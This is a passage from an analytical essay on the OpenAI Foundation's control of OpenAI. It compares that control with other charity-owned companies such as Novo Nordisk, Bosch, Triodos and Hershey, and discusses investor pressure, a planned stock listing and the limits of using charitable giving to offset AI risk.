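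Investors seem to have most power over a charitable owner when the company needs more of their money. Novo Nordisk, by contrast, pays for its work mostly out of its own profits, so it could go against its investors' wishes. Some large investors opposed Lars Rebien Sørensen's election as chair in 2025, but the Foundation's votes prevailed.

Eldar and Ørberg also overstate Microsoft's part in the events of 2023 when they write that it imposed its strategy through Altman. The employees' threat to leave was at least as important, and many of them owned shares, so they were investors as well as staff. The evidence supports a broader version of their argument, that a charity's control is weak against anyone who can withdraw something the company cannot replace, such as capital, staff or a main customer's payments.

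OpenAI still depends heavily on new capital. Between September and December 2026 it had to cut its fundraising target from $30 billion to at most $20 billion, EconoTimes reports. Investors can influence such a company even without votes by declining to invest.

Eldar and Ørberg propose that a charity's board should be independent of anyone with a financial stake in the company, and that charities should disclose who the outside investors are. They say no country explicitly requires either. Better Society Capital, a British firm that finances social enterprises, has stricter limits of its own. A charity has 80% of the votes, commercial investors such as banks can have no more than 5%, and the firm can pay out at most half of its cumulative after-tax profits.

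At OpenAI, a rule about investors would miss many conflicts of interest. It would cover a director who owned OpenAI shares, but perhaps not one who ran a major customer or owned part of a supplier. It also wouldn't address the Foundation's own stake in OpenAI, which now gives the Foundation some of the same motives as the investors Eldar and Ørberg worry about.

They admit that independence may not be enough when a company's purpose is hard to measure. A regulator can certify that a lender serves poor borrowers, but it would struggle to certify that an AI company benefits humanity. For such companies they recommend regular disclosure and a supervisor that could remove a charity's board if the board persistently refused to use its votes for the mission. Britain's Charity Commission can already remove trustees, but in the United States an attorney general would normally have to go to court.

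### Companies that separate control from money

The OpenAI Foundation's control comes from its Class N shares, which are separate from its equity, so it could keep control without any financial stake in the company. Several other companies also separate control from equity, but there is no well-documented case of the controlling body using its power to make investors give up profit for the mission.

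Bosch, the German engineering company, separates equity from votes almost completely. The Robert Bosch Stiftung, a charity, has 94% of the equity, while a separate body called Robert Bosch Industrietreuhand has 93% of the votes and only 0.01% of the equity. The Bosch family has most of the rest. If the Industrietreuhand made Bosch give up €100 million, the charity would lose €94 million and the Industrietreuhand about €10,000. Bosch is close to the reverse of OpenAI, because its charity receives the money and somebody else makes the decisions.

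Patagonia also separates votes from profits, partly for tax reasons. The nonprofit that receives most of the profits does not manage the company, so US law treats its income as passive and does not tax it. Patagonia's founder designed the trust that holds the votes so that he and his family could guarantee the company's environmental commitments. Patagonia has no outside investors, so it offers no evidence of what would happen if the trust came into conflict with them.

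Cafédirect does have outside investors. A nonprofit called the Guardian Share Company holds its golden share, which lets it veto changes. This power is much narrower than the OpenAI Foundation's, because the Guardian Share Company cannot choose the directors. There is no publicly known case of it using the veto, though the threat alone may have been enough to deter changes.

Triodos Bank in the Netherlands is the closest match to the Class N arrangement. It lends to environmental, social and cultural projects. A foundation called SAAT holds all the voting shares and issues receipts to investors, who get the financial return but not the votes. Investors therefore cannot vote to push the bank into more profitable lending.

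Triodos's investors came into conflict with the bank over access to their money. In January 2021 the bank suspended trading in the receipts because too many people wanted to sell, and trading did not resume until 2023, at much lower prices. Many investors were angry but had little formal power to change the decision. The dispute shows how few options investors have when someone else holds the votes, but it is not an example of a charitable owner giving up profit for its purpose, because the bank was protecting its capital.

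OpenAI's two delayed models may be the best example so far, but the committee's power over releases comes from a contract as well as from the Foundation's control of the board.

### Would OpenAI be the first charity-controlled company to list?

OpenAI would not be the first charity to take a company it controls public. Hershey listed in 1927, nine years after Milton Hershey gave his shares to a charitable trust. Outside the United States, the Wellcome Trust listed its drug company in 1986. Aguilar and Bracy write that OpenAI will be the first 501(c)(3) charity to do so, referring to the section of the US tax code that exempts charities from income tax. That is technically true, but only because Congress did not give the section that number until 1954.

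Ford Motor Company is another close American comparison. The Ford Foundation owned most of its equity and sold shares when the company listed in 1956, but the Ford family held voting control.

Anthropic also went public before OpenAI, and a trust can appoint most of its directors. Eldar and Ørberg treat Anthropic as a company under nonprofit control, but the trust is a Delaware purpose trust, not a 501(c)(3) charity.

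A narrower and more plausible claim is that OpenAI could be the first American company to go public while controlled by a charity that uses its control to keep the business to the charity's purpose. Hershey's trust wanted income for a school, so the trust and the other investors both wanted profit. OpenAI's investors would be buying shares in a company whose directors must ignore shareholders' interests on questions of safety.

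OpenAI has also delayed its listing. *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public in 2026* (Revell, 2026) reports that in September Altman ruled out a listing that year and said OpenAI wanted to put safety and alignment (making AI systems act as people intend) first. If that was the main reason, OpenAI put its mission ahead of an early chance to raise money. But Altman announced the delay as the company's chief executive, and no order from the Foundation is publicly known. Investors' weak interest that autumn was also a commercial reason to wait.

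### Where every comparison weakens

OpenAI's need for capital sets it apart from the mature companies in the table. Carlsberg had to raise a large sum in 2008 to buy part of a rival, but it was already profitable and could soon fund itself from its earnings again. OpenAI has to keep raising money from investors, and a delay for safety reasons could reduce its income just when it needs to persuade them to pay a high price. This makes restraint more expensive for OpenAI than for a company like Carlsberg.

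The OpenAI Foundation's purpose is also broader than those of the other owners, and OpenAI has described it in different ways. Fortune reports that the mission statement in its tax filings changed six times over nine filings, and the 2025 form no longer mentions safety. These changes don't alter the mission in the company's certificate, but that doesn't mention safety either, so a lot depends on how the directors interpret it. By contrast, Hershey's trustees had to ask a court before they could spend money on a medical centre.

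Decisions at the older companies usually left time for someone to object. The Wellcome Trust took nine years to sell its company, and the High Court had to approve the main steps. At Hershey, 41 days passed between the first news of the sale and the injunction. But a new AI model can reach millions of people on the day of its release, and OpenAI cannot take back a model that it has published for anyone to download. Novo Nordisk's owner can also rely on medicines regulators, who examine a drug for years before patients can buy it. AI models face no approval process of that length, so the OpenAI Foundation's committee must do more of the checking itself, with few staff and mostly the company's own information.

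Finally, giving money away cannot repair some of the harm that OpenAI might do. If Novo Nordisk charges too much for a drug, its foundation could in principle use some of the profit to treat patients who cannot afford it. But suppose an AI model would earn OpenAI $10 billion and had a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage would be $10 billion, while the Foundation's share of the profit would be about $2.6 billion, so giving away all of it would cover only about a quarter of the expected damage. Paul Christiano, one of the Foundation's directors, has also warned of a permanent loss of control over AI, which no grant could reverse.
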